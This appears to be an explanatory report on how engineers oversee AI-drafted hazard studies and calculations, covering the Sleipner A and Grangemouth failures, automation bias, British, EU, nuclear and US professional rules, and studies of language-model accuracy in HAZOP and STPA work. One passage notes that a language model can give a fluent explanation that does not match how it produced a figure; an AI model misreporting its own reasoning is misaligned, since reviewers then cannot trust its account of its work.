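# Human oversight and operator skill in AI-assisted engineering decisions

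## What engineers are asked to do when they check an AI's work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in engineering means that a person monitors an AI system's outputs, judges them, and can stop or change the actions based on them. Engineers now use AI to draft hazard studies, calculations, maintenance advice and code, and someone has to check each draft before anyone acts on it. Engineers faced the same difficulty before AI, when they handed their calculations to computers. The loss of the Sleipner A platform in 1991 is a well-documented case.

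### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a North Sea gas platform that the Norwegian state oil company Statoil planned to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August 1991 the contractor was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck when a wall gave way. Water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank in about 18 minutes, which gave all 22 people on board time to get off unhurt, as Lindberg recounts in *Sleipner A GBS*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. The loss totalled about $700 million.

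The base had 24 cells. Between them, where the straight inner walls met, were small triangular shafts called tricells. These were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand the pressure of the fjord. The designers had calculated the forces in those walls by finite element analysis, in which software divides a structure into small pieces (here 23,000) and computes the forces on each. In the area that failed, the computed shear forces, which push one slice of wall sideways past the next, were 53% of the correct values. Statoil's investigators published that figure two months after the sinking, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991).

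*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a worked exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, gives a short hand calculation that produces the right answer. The wall behaves like a beam with water pressing evenly along it, so by symmetry each end carries half the load. Under a pressure of 1 newton per square metre, a 5-metre span carries 5 newtons for every metre of height, and each end takes 2.5. The wall failed under about 65 metres of water, or roughly 650 kilonewtons per square metre, so each end carried about 1,600 kilonewtons per metre of height. An answer at 53% of that would be about 860 kilonewtons.

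Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* why engineers who checked parts of the design by hand missed the problem in the tricells. The software tested several thousand locations against several hundred load cases and identified the critical ones, which the engineers could then check manually. But the analysis had underestimated the load on the tricell walls, and the design code's formula had overestimated their strength, predicting failure under 120 metres of water, almost twice the real figure. The same errors that made the design unsafe therefore kept the software from identifying the ends of the tricell walls as critical locations for the engineers to check. An expensive, very formal quality assurance procedure also missed the errors.

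Statoil found that the designers had also detailed the reinforcement badly and had never designed the tricell joint separately. It concluded that the design would have been wrong even if the computer had calculated the forces correctly. A hand check would have revealed the problem with the load, but someone would still have had to follow it up. Statoil needed a replacement quickly, so the engineers designed the new base by hand, with methods from the slide-rule era, instead of waiting for the software to be repaired. Most of the base was built before the new computer results arrived.

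### Where AI now enters engineering decisions

Finite element software applies fixed equations, so a mistake like Sleipner's recurs on every run and an investigator can trace it. Mistakes by large language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data, are harder to trace. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity. It questions whether anyone can reliably assure such general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure when its outputs are hard to reproduce and can be fluent but false.

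The most detailed account of industrial AI use comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 use cases from 14 sectors and sorted them into four main areas.

| Area of use | Share of cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% | Drafting risk assessments and procedures, finding trends in accident reports, helping with hazard studies |
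| Control of plant and equipment | 21.0% | Driverless vehicles, warehouse robots, setting fill limits in process plant |
| Occupational monitoring | 16.2% | Cameras that detect missing protective equipment, fatigue alerts for drivers |
| Maintenance systems | 3.6% | Predicting faults from sensor data, inspecting structures by drone |
| Other | 33.2% | Cases that fitted none of the four descriptions closely enough |

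On a finer breakdown, the largest use was writing health and safety documents, at about a quarter of all cases. One firm reported that the language model GPT-4 wrote its safety documents with more than 90% accuracy. The entry does not define accuracy, but on a plain reading up to one item in ten could be wrong, and the firm relied on its managers to find the errors. It also did not use the model for high-risk operations.

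Respondents worried that staff would rely too heavily on AI, grow less vigilant and lose safety-critical expertise. They also worried about alarms so frequent that people ignore them, safety assessments that miss or understate hazards, and systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. The controls they described were human approval of safety-critical outputs, competence requirements, and separate safety systems without AI. HSE states that employers in Great Britain must assess the risks of AI that affects health and safety at work.

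These figures are a rough guide. The survey ran from August to November 2024, before the current generation of AI systems. HSE distributed it largely through LinkedIn, so respondents selected themselves. They described their own systems, some with little idea of the underlying technology, and HSE staff added cases they knew of. The sorting was also approximate. In the finer breakdown, drone inspection makes up 6.1% of cases, more than the whole maintenance category it belongs to. The study is good evidence that these uses exist but weak evidence of how common they are. Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026) reports a newer American survey of 1,053 safety leaders and professionals, which found energy, chemicals, and oil and gas among the leading adopters, though Wolters Kluwer sells software to that market.

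### Terms

The terms below have fixed meanings here. "Operator" is broader than in ordinary plant usage.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A person monitors an AI system's outputs, judges them and can stop or change what follows from them | An engineer reads an AI-drafted maintenance plan and refuses the longer inspection interval it gives for one pump. |
| Operator | Anyone who acts on or reviews the AI's output in engineering work | A technician who follows an AI's ranking of alarms is an operator, and so is a design engineer who signs an AI-drafted calculation. |
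| Challenge | Questioning an output on technical grounds and having the question settled before the decision | A piping engineer asks which corrosion rate lies behind a wall thickness, and the team holds the order until it has the answer. |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not mention | A technician sees a gauge that contradicts the AI's diagnosis and follows the diagnosis anyway. |
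| Deskilling | Loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of use | After years of reviewing software output, a structural engineer can no longer size a beam by hand. |
| Never-skilling | Failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it | A graduate who has only ever edited AI-drafted hazard studies cannot begin one from a blank sheet. |
| Unaided performance | How well a person does the task with the AI switched off | Working alone, an engineer finds seven of the ten known hazards in a test case. |
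| Fallback | People doing the work themselves when the AI fails, is unavailable or meets a case it cannot handle | The diagnostic system is down, so the shift team traces a compressor fault from the instrument readings. |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that people use but have not written down, and may be unable to state fully | A fitter can hear that a bearing is about to fail but cannot describe the sound. |
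| Institutional knowledge | What an organisation knows about its own plant, designs and past decisions, in records and in people | An old file and one retired engineer hold the reason why the site moved a valve in 2009. |

Automation bias, which experimenters have measured in pilots and others, includes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Such errors can arise as they did with Sleipner, where the software did not flag the tricell walls and nobody checked them. Deskilling (losing a skill) and never-skilling (never learning it) are hard to tell apart by observation, since in both cases the person cannot do the task, but a refresher course can only restore a skill the person once had.

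Three methods of hazard analysis also need explaining.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process section by section and asks what happens if flow, pressure, level and so on deviate from what the designers intended. For each deviation the team records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any further action.

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as a burst vessel, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. If two safeguards must both fail for the vessel to burst, and each fails one time in a hundred, the calculated chance of a burst is one in ten thousand, provided nothing can disable both at once.

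In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work in the opposite direction. They list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure forward to its effect on the system. Teams often score the failures for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and deal with the highest scores first.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is a classic statement of the respondents' worry about lost expertise. It is mainly about process plants, where a computer runs the plant in normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong.

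Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people. The rest tends to include the hard cases: noticing that the system has gone wrong, working out why and taking control. Operators usually take over when the plant is already misbehaving, so they need more skill than usual. But they are likely to have less, because they no longer get practice from the routine work. She cited studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process settled smoothly, while under inexperienced ones it swung back and forth around the target. She argued that an expert who has spent years only watching may have become inexperienced again.

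Knowledge fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state. Someone who has to rescue an automated plant in a hurry has no such preparation. Watching a plant is also no substitute for running it, and Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The company installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to judge whether the computer was right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

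She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest spending on operator training. She also noted a concern, now called never-skilling, that the systems of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies of control rooms and cockpits and ran no experiment of her own. Only part of her argument applies to an engineer reviewing a document. The engineer can stop, fetch a drawing or repeat a calculation, so her points about attention and instant recall matter less. The engineer also does not have to redo everything the computer did, as the Sleipner hand calculation shows. Her point about practice applies much more strongly, because doing analyses is how engineers learn which quick calculation to try. Feedback may even be scarcer in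 design work, because a control room operator often sees the result of a bad move within minutes, while a mistake in a hazard study can go unnoticed until a valve fails.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that the better the system, the more work people hand over, and the less able they become to spot the errors that remain. This is plausible, but the person and the machine together may still miss fewer errors than before. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in every hundred entries of a hazard study and a practised reviewer catches eight of them, so two get through. A better AI makes two errors per hundred entries, and a reviewer who is out of practice catches 30% of them, so on average 1.4 get through. The final document has improved even though the reviewer has become much worse. However, the organisation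 has lost the reviewer's skill as a fallback, and it may not notice until the AI is unavailable or meets a case it cannot handle.

### A separator, a draft and one reviewer

HAZOPs take a lot of expert time, so they are an obvious candidate for AI help. Liang and Sin (2026) are investigating language-model workflows for them. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tried a language model on the early stages of a HAZOP of a portable water production system.

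Consider a gas separator, a vessel in which liquid drops out of a stream of gas. It is rated for 10 bar, and gas reaches it from an 80-bar system through an inlet valve that can fail open. A language model drafts the HAZOP and one engineer reviews it, an arrangement known as AI-first review. The figures are illustrative. One row of the draft reads:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
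|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pressure | Inlet valve fails open | Pressure exceeds 10 bar; vessel may rupture | Relief valve; high-pressure trip that closes a separate shutdown valve | None |

The cause, the consequence and the safeguards are all reasonable, but "None" is doubtful. Whether the engineer questions it depends first on skill. A skilled reviewer asks what the relief valve was designed for. Its designers sized it for a fire outside the vessel, so it can release 12 tonnes of gas an hour, but the inlet valve lets in 40 when wide open. Flow through a relief valve rises roughly in proportion to the pressure beneath it. If the gas outlet is shut, the separator would have to reach more than three times its rated pressure before the relief valve could keep up, so the vessel's safety depends on the trip.

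How thoroughly an engineer can check an AI's draft depends on the conditions of the review. If the draft has 180 rows and the engineer has six hours, each row gets two minutes, but finding a relief valve's data sheet and doing the calculation might take thirty. The engineer also needs the authority to hold the document back until someone answers a question, and a lone reviewer has no HAZOP team to ask.

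The engineer also has to check the trip itself, and skill and time are not enough for that, because the answer depends on this particular plant. The same question was central to an explosion at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, which killed one man in March 1987. Gas at 155 bar broke through from one separator into another with a design pressure of 10.7 bar. As at the imaginary separator, designers had sized the relief valve for a fire and not for gas breakthrough, as HSE notes in *The Hydrocracker Explosion and Fire at BP Oil, Grangemouth Refinery*. The evidence showed that someone had manually opened the control valve between the vessels, which had not failed. A trip should have closed it again when the liquid ran low.

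According to HSE's full investigation report, *The fires and explosion at BP Oil Grangemouth Refinery Ltd*, a specialist contractor studied the refinery's pressure relief in 1980, assumed that that trip would work and recommended no extra relief. The investigators estimated that somebody disconnected it around two years later. Wilson, an HSE inspector, writes in *The Human Factor in Safe Plant Operation* that nobody could find a record of the change and that the plant's diagrams still showed the trip in place. A language model working from those diagrams would have listed it as a safeguard, and a reviewer who checked the draft against the same diagrams would have agreed.

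Many of the operators knew that the trip did not work, because they had taken the liquid below the trip point and seen the valve stay open. The line had no flow meter, but they could estimate the flow at each valve opening, and their estimates closely matched the investigators' calculations. But operators and maintenance staff presumed that the plant no longer needed the trip, and experienced operators passed that belief on to the new ones they trained. In fact, the contractor's study had depended on the trip working.

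## What laws and regulators require of the human check

A rule on human oversight can require that someone review the AI's output, or that the reviewer be able to find errors in it. A signature is enough to prove that a review took place, but proving that the reviewer can find errors takes evidence about the reviewer. The rules that apply to engineering differ in how much of this evidence, if any, they require.

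The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts four conditions for human reviewers in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), drawn from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means to override the system, the information to evaluate its decisions, the freedom in practice to overrule it, and intentions that suit the role. Polish employment offices failed to meet several of these conditions between 2014 and 2019, when they used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

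EDPS wrote these conditions for decisions about people, such as welfare and credit, but they also fit an engineering review well. They do not guarantee that the reviewer is skilled. The engineer who reviews the separator study may be free to change "None" in the action column, have the relief valve's data sheet, face no penalty for delay and want a safe plant. But if that engineer does not know which question to ask about the valve, they will still approve the row.

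### Great Britain

HSE's published position does not specifically require a person to check an AI's output. The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 sets goals and lets employers choose how to meet them, so HSE applies it to AI as it would to any other technology. Employers must assess the risks, including cyber security threats, and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable".

British courts take that phrase to mean that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution, section 40 of the Act puts the burden on the employer to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. At an illustrative £100 an hour for engineers, checking the relief valve in the 180-row draft takes half an hour and costs £50, which no employer could call grossly disproportionate to the risk of a burst vessel. Checking every row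 this way would take 90 hours and cost £9,000, so the employer has a better argument for refusing. If 20 of the rows describe events that could kill someone, checking those in depth takes 10 hours and costs £1,000, and an employer would struggle to justify leaving it out.

An employer who relies on a reviewer to control a risk also needs a reviewer who can do it. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require employers to appoint competent people to help them meet their safety duties. People count as competent if they have enough training and experience or knowledge, and other qualities. This requirement is general and sets no standard for how many of an AI's errors a reviewer should find. An employer could cite, as evidence of competence, twenty years of experience that the engineer gained before anyone used AI.

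HSE may become more specific in the guidance it plans to publish in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. The version of its position published in 2025 did not include this commitment, and the guidance does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), by an HSE scientist, proposes adapting HAZOP and similar techniques to assess the risks of AI-driven autonomous systems. HSE funded the work but has not necessarily adopted it as policy.

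Two research projects concern the reviewer more directly. The first is Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments (SAFEHAZ), which HSE's Science and Research Centre leads in partnership with Emlyn Square. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, chose it as one of 20 projects from more than 300 applications. Each project could receive up to £200,000, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. HSE now uses the past tense to describe research on the safe use of AI in process safety that the institute also supported. This appears to be the same project.

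The second project, ThinkSHARP, investigates how cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool) affects human performance in major-hazard and critical infrastructure industries. For the project, Emlyn Square ran an anonymous ten-minute survey that closed in April 2026, and HSE (2026) invited respondents to volunteer for follow-up interviews. Surveys and interviews can show how engineers use AI and what worries them, but the project would also need to measure performance to show whether those engineers would catch a wrong entry in a hazard study. Neither project appears to have published findings by early December 2026.

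### The European Union

The European Union wrote human oversight into law in its AI Act of 2024. The Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use them in their work. Three of its articles concern the person doing the checking.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
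| 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26, deployers' duties | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The 2024 text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about design. Providers must supply a system that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, although people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. A provider could meet all these requirements with a good interface and clear instructions, even if the reviewers at the company buying the system cannot use either.

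Article 26 applies to the deployer, and of the three it comes closest to requiring a competent person. But it sets no test or pass mark, and it leaves the deployer to decide how much competence is necessary. A deployer could read it as requiring either evidence that reviewers find errors or a job description and a training certificate.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of literacy, because legislators thought the old duty too heavy, particularly for smaller companies. Staff no longer have a set level to reach, so a company could probably comply by running a course, regardless of what its engineers learned from it.

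The same law postponed the high-risk rules, most of which were due to start in August 2026. They now apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the standards for how to comply were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes how the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out only in October 2026. It covers quality management, so companies still have no official European standard for designing or staffing human oversight under the Act.

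An engineer who drafts a hazard study with a general language model probably falls outside the high-risk rules. AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside body's approval, such as pressure equipment, or a safety component in running certain infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A language model that writes a HAZOP produces a document and is not a component of such products or infrastructure. Since the 2026 amendment, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and systems meant solely to assist users do not qualify.

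A company that sells a dedicated HAZOP tool might find it harder to argue that the tool falls outside this definition, since a HAZOP is meant to prevent accidents. But the tool would also have to be a component of a product or of the infrastructure's operation, and software that drafts a study at the design stage does not appear to be one. An AI that reads live pressures in a gas network and closes valves to prevent a rupture is much more likely to qualify. A company that adapted a general language model for that job could take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

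The AI Act therefore regulates the trip more closely than the study that decides whether a plant needs one. The contractor's 1980 study for Grangemouth was not part of the plant, but nobody fitted extra pressure relief because of what the study assumed about the trip. National safety law still covers such studies, but Article 4, the weakest of the three AI Act provisions, is likely to be the only one that covers an engineer's check of an AI-drafted study.

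### Nuclear regulators

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) discuss the reviewer's ability in more detail in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the system acts. An AI that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems can do serious damage, but people have time to verify its output before they act on it. The regulators call for "a robust verification process" here because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. An AI-drafted hazard study for a reactor's safety systems would belong in this group.

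They also show how a use that seems harmless can affect safety. In their example, an AI studies maintenance records for a power station's turbine and identifies jobs the station could do less often. With less maintenance, the turbine trips more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection systems have to act more often than they should. An engineer who judged each proposed cut only by its effect on the turbine could approve all of them.

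Reactor operators can memorise the logic behind their instruments and compare one instrument with another, so they usually notice when something is wrong. With many AI systems, they can't see how an output was produced. The regulators warn that some operators may second-guess everything the AI does, while others may trust it so much that they stop monitoring it and are no longer an effective backup. They suggest training people to recognise an AI failure, take over from the AI and bring it back into service afterwards. They also suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists, which would give an organisation some protection against deskilling.

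The regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, so none of this is binding. An older federal regulation, 10 CFR 55.59, is binding, and it requires operators at American nuclear power plants to pass periodic written examinations and an annual operating test to keep their individual licences. This clearly requires operators to be competent and gives the regulator evidence to inspect. But the rule applies to people at the controls, and an engineer who reviews an AI-drafted calculation for the same plant takes no equivalent test.

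A later report by the consultancy Adelard, hosted by the British nuclear regulator ONR since March 2026, discusses at length monitors that limit what an AI system can do. These limits reduce the damage if a human overseer misses something. They suit an AI that controls equipment better than one that writes hazard studies, because a monitor can keep a valve within a safe range, but a study has no comparable range that would reveal a missing hazard.

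### Professional duty in the United States

American states license professional engineers and hold them personally answerable for the work they seal. The engineer must be in "responsible charge" of the work, which licensing laws typically define as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers takes this to mean involvement from conception to completion. Under its policy, an engineer who only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them, with no part in the design, is not in responsible charge.

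Read strictly, that policy rules out the simplest kind of AI-first review, in which the engineer first sees the design as a finished draft. Choosing the inputs, setting the design criteria and sending drafts back for correction partly resembles supervising a junior colleague, and an engineer might argue that it counts as supervision. But a supervisor usually knows what a junior tends to get wrong, and can ask how the junior reached a figure and expect the answer to describe what happened. A language model can give a fluent explanation that does not match how it produced the figure.

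NSPE's Board of Ethical Review addressed AI in Case 24-02. An engineer whose more experienced mentor had retired used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to produce design documents for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against professional literature but gave the design documents only a high-level review. The client then found misaligned dimensions, and the documents lacked safety features that local regulations required. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the design, though it did not object to the use of AI as such. It also criticised the engineer for giving the client's private information to the AI tool without permission.

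The same engineer was present for both pieces of work, so presence cannot explain why one was acceptable and the other was not. The board looked at how the engineer had carried out each check. NSPE's code also requires engineers to work only in areas where they are competent. However, the board's opinions are advisory, and professional bodies and licensing boards usually investigate after a complaint, when somebody has already found the mistake. Many states also exempt engineers who work for industrial companies from licensing, so a refinery engineer who reviews an AI-drafted HAZOP may have no formal duty of responsible charge.

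### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compares what 41 such policies expect of people with research on what people do. The research suggests that people often cannot judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and that they defer to it when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will check it, and when the system does harm, the person takes the blame.

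The EDPS describes a similar pattern in medicine. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect, and its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors. Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge its recommendations. Engineering companies can make the same assumption. One firm in the survey by Chambers and colleagues did so when it left its managers to find the mistakes in AI-written safety documents.

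Suppose a company requires an engineer to sign every row of the 180-row HAZOP, and the AI has made an error in each of nine rows (5%). One engineer finds and corrects eight of the errors, leaving one. Another, reviewing the same study, finds and corrects three, leaving six. Both versions have 180 signatures, so an auditor who checks only that the review took place would pass both.

Besides signatures, a rule can require a company to show that its reviewers catch errors, for instance by planting known ones, and to stop relying on the review if they do not. Green recommends something close to this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the justification and evidence. The organisation that wants the system would bear the burden of proof, much as an employer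 already does in court under section 40 of the British Act.

Engineering can meet such a rule more easily than many of the government services Green studied. An engineer can calculate how much gas a relief valve can release and compare the result with the AI's entry, whereas the fair decision in a welfare case is not always certain. Reviews of hazard studies are harder to score, because no list of hazards is certain to be complete. A test with known errors would also give little evidence of whether a reviewer can catch kinds of error that nobody thought to include. A reviewer who passes this year may fail in three years, after more practice at approving drafts and less at writing them, so a rule that required proof only once would gradually come to ensure only that a reviewer was present.

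## Judging what the AI can and cannot do in the engineering task

An engineer who has two minutes for each row of a 180-row hazard study cannot check every row in depth. To choose which rows to spend half an hour on, the engineer needs to know where the AI tends to go wrong. One accuracy figure for the whole study is little help, because the same model can describe a hazard well and then misjudge its severity.

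### Testing the AI on past cases

To draft a HAZOP, the AI has to read the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's equipment, pipes and instruments. It then proposes causes, works out consequences, lists safeguards, judges whether they are adequate and suggests actions. An organisation that scores the AI on each task separately can tell its reviewers which columns of the draft to distrust.

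Engineers score the AI by giving it the inputs to old studies and comparing its drafts with what the organisation now knows. Unpublished studies are best, since the model may have been trained on published ones. Studies that were later corrected, perhaps after an incident, are especially useful because they involve hazards that a competent team missed.

The engineers should save the AI's first draft before anyone comments on it. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, tested ChatGPT on risk analyses with known answers for four kinds of machinery, including motorised gates and printing presses. ChatGPT agreed fully with the known answers on all four, but only after rounds of expert feedback. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. An expert who knows the answer can steer a model towards it in much the same way, but nobody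 can do this for a new design whose answer is unknown.

An AI's omissions need to be counted separately from its errors. Suppose an organisation tests an AI on three old HAZOPs that together contain 200 known hazard scenarios. The AI writes 190 rows, of which 160 match known scenarios, 18 describe real hazards that the original teams missed, and 12 are wrong. So 178 of the 190 rows (94%) are correct. But the AI left out 40 of the known scenarios. The 18 new ones bring the total to at least 218 scenarios, and the AI found 178 of them, or at most 82%.

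If the 180-row separator draft is similar, about 11 of its rows are wrong and at least 38 scenarios are missing. A reviewer who spends all six hours reading rows may find the errors but will probably not notice the missing scenarios. If the test also showed that most omissions involved start-up and maintenance, the reviewer could set aside an hour to think through those operations.

A small test can miss errors that the AI makes regularly. If an AI gets one row in ten wrong, 30 rows picked at random still have a 4% chance of all being correct (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). Ruling out an error rate of one in a hundred with similar confidence takes about 300 rows. The organisation also has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

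### Studies of language models in hazard analysis

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. They used the January 2023 release, which ran GPT-3. Their method was systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that could lead to an accident if a controller gives them, fails to give them or times them badly. One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outgoing water above 90°C. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the inflow valve does not affect the water's temperature, although incoming cold water cools the tank.

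Of the 78 responses, 64% contained some useful text and 59% contained something incorrect. By word count, only 35% of the text was both correct and useful. The incorrect share rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still far simpler than a process plant. Each question named the control action in advance, so the study could not show which control actions ChatGPT would have left out. Fulford and colleagues, who presented their HAZOP of a portable water system at the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, asked system experts to judge coverage as well as accuracy and usefulness. They also split the task into several prompts and gave the model worked examples.

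Other studies found high error rates in newer models, including two cited in *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering. *Hazard analysis in the era of AI* (Charalampidou et al., 2024) found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed expert correction. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Qi et al., 2025) tested four leading models and found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, so a reviewer would have had to reject or rewrite most of them.

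Models also had trouble connecting one part of an analysis with another. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, did not follow up on their own earlier outputs. A HAZOP depends on such follow-up, because a low liquid level in one vessel can let high-pressure gas into the next, as at Grangemouth. In *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025), a generative AI struggled to categorise 800 recommendations from process hazard analyses or find trends in them, though it showed some promise in straightforward engineering evaluations.

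The length of a draft does not show whether it is complete. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ran an STPA tool with models from five vendors and got between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some of that spread probably comes from differences between the systems, but a reviewer with a list of 45 cannot tell from the count alone whether the system is simple or the model stopped early.

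The error rates in the studies from 2023 to 2025 are no guide to a draft written in December 2026, because developers have since released much stronger models. A more recent paper, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), tested nine models on 1,000 car hazard analyses from a set of 3,000 that certified safety engineers had produced in industry. All the cases involve the same malfunction, drive force that the driver did not ask for. The models had to describe the hazard and rate its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid harm (controllability). A fixed table in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, turns the three ratings into a safety level.

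GPT-5.5 scored 0.978 out of 1 for identifying who was at risk, but only 0.200 for matching the chain of events in the experts' version, and no model scored higher on the latter. It also had the best score for rating the safety level, 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A few simple rules based on facts such as speed and distance scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of safety-relevant cases that the models wrongly put in the bottom category, which calls for no special safety measures, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

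The model also overstated the risk in one case, where a person was crossing the road 33 metres ahead of a car already slowing from 40 km/h. The experts judged the situation easy to control, but the model gave it the worst controllability rating, which raised the safety level from B to D, the strictest. In another case the model left out that the road ran downhill. The scenario printed in the paper does not mention a hill either, so the low scores may partly reflect facts that only the experts had.

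### What current models do well and badly

Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.5, and no published hazard analysis study appears to cover those released in autumn 2026. The best evidence about them comes from related tasks, including calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

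Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When the experts looked again, they found that those answers were right and that their own solutions contained subtle errors. An organisation that tests an AI against old calculations should expect to find some errors in those calculations, and should recheck both the calculation and the AI's answer whenever they disagree.

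A process engineer would recognize some of the other models' mistakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied a published paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged to a four-dimensional problem. Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, once used a paper's starting data although the question specified different data. A draft that relies on a relief valve's fire rating to deal with gas from a failed inlet valve makes the same kind of error, because the rating is correct but applies to other conditions.

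Every problem in the test stated what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach that stage only after they have chosen a question and turned it into something they can compute. A current model could very probably work out whether the separator's relief valve can release 40 tonnes of gas an hour, but in a HAZOP somebody first has to think of asking that question.

Reading drawings is a separate skill. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a group counted as correct only if the model answered all four variants correctly four times each. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The visual questions included counting objects,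 reading symbols and following arrows, all of which an engineer does when reading a piping diagram.

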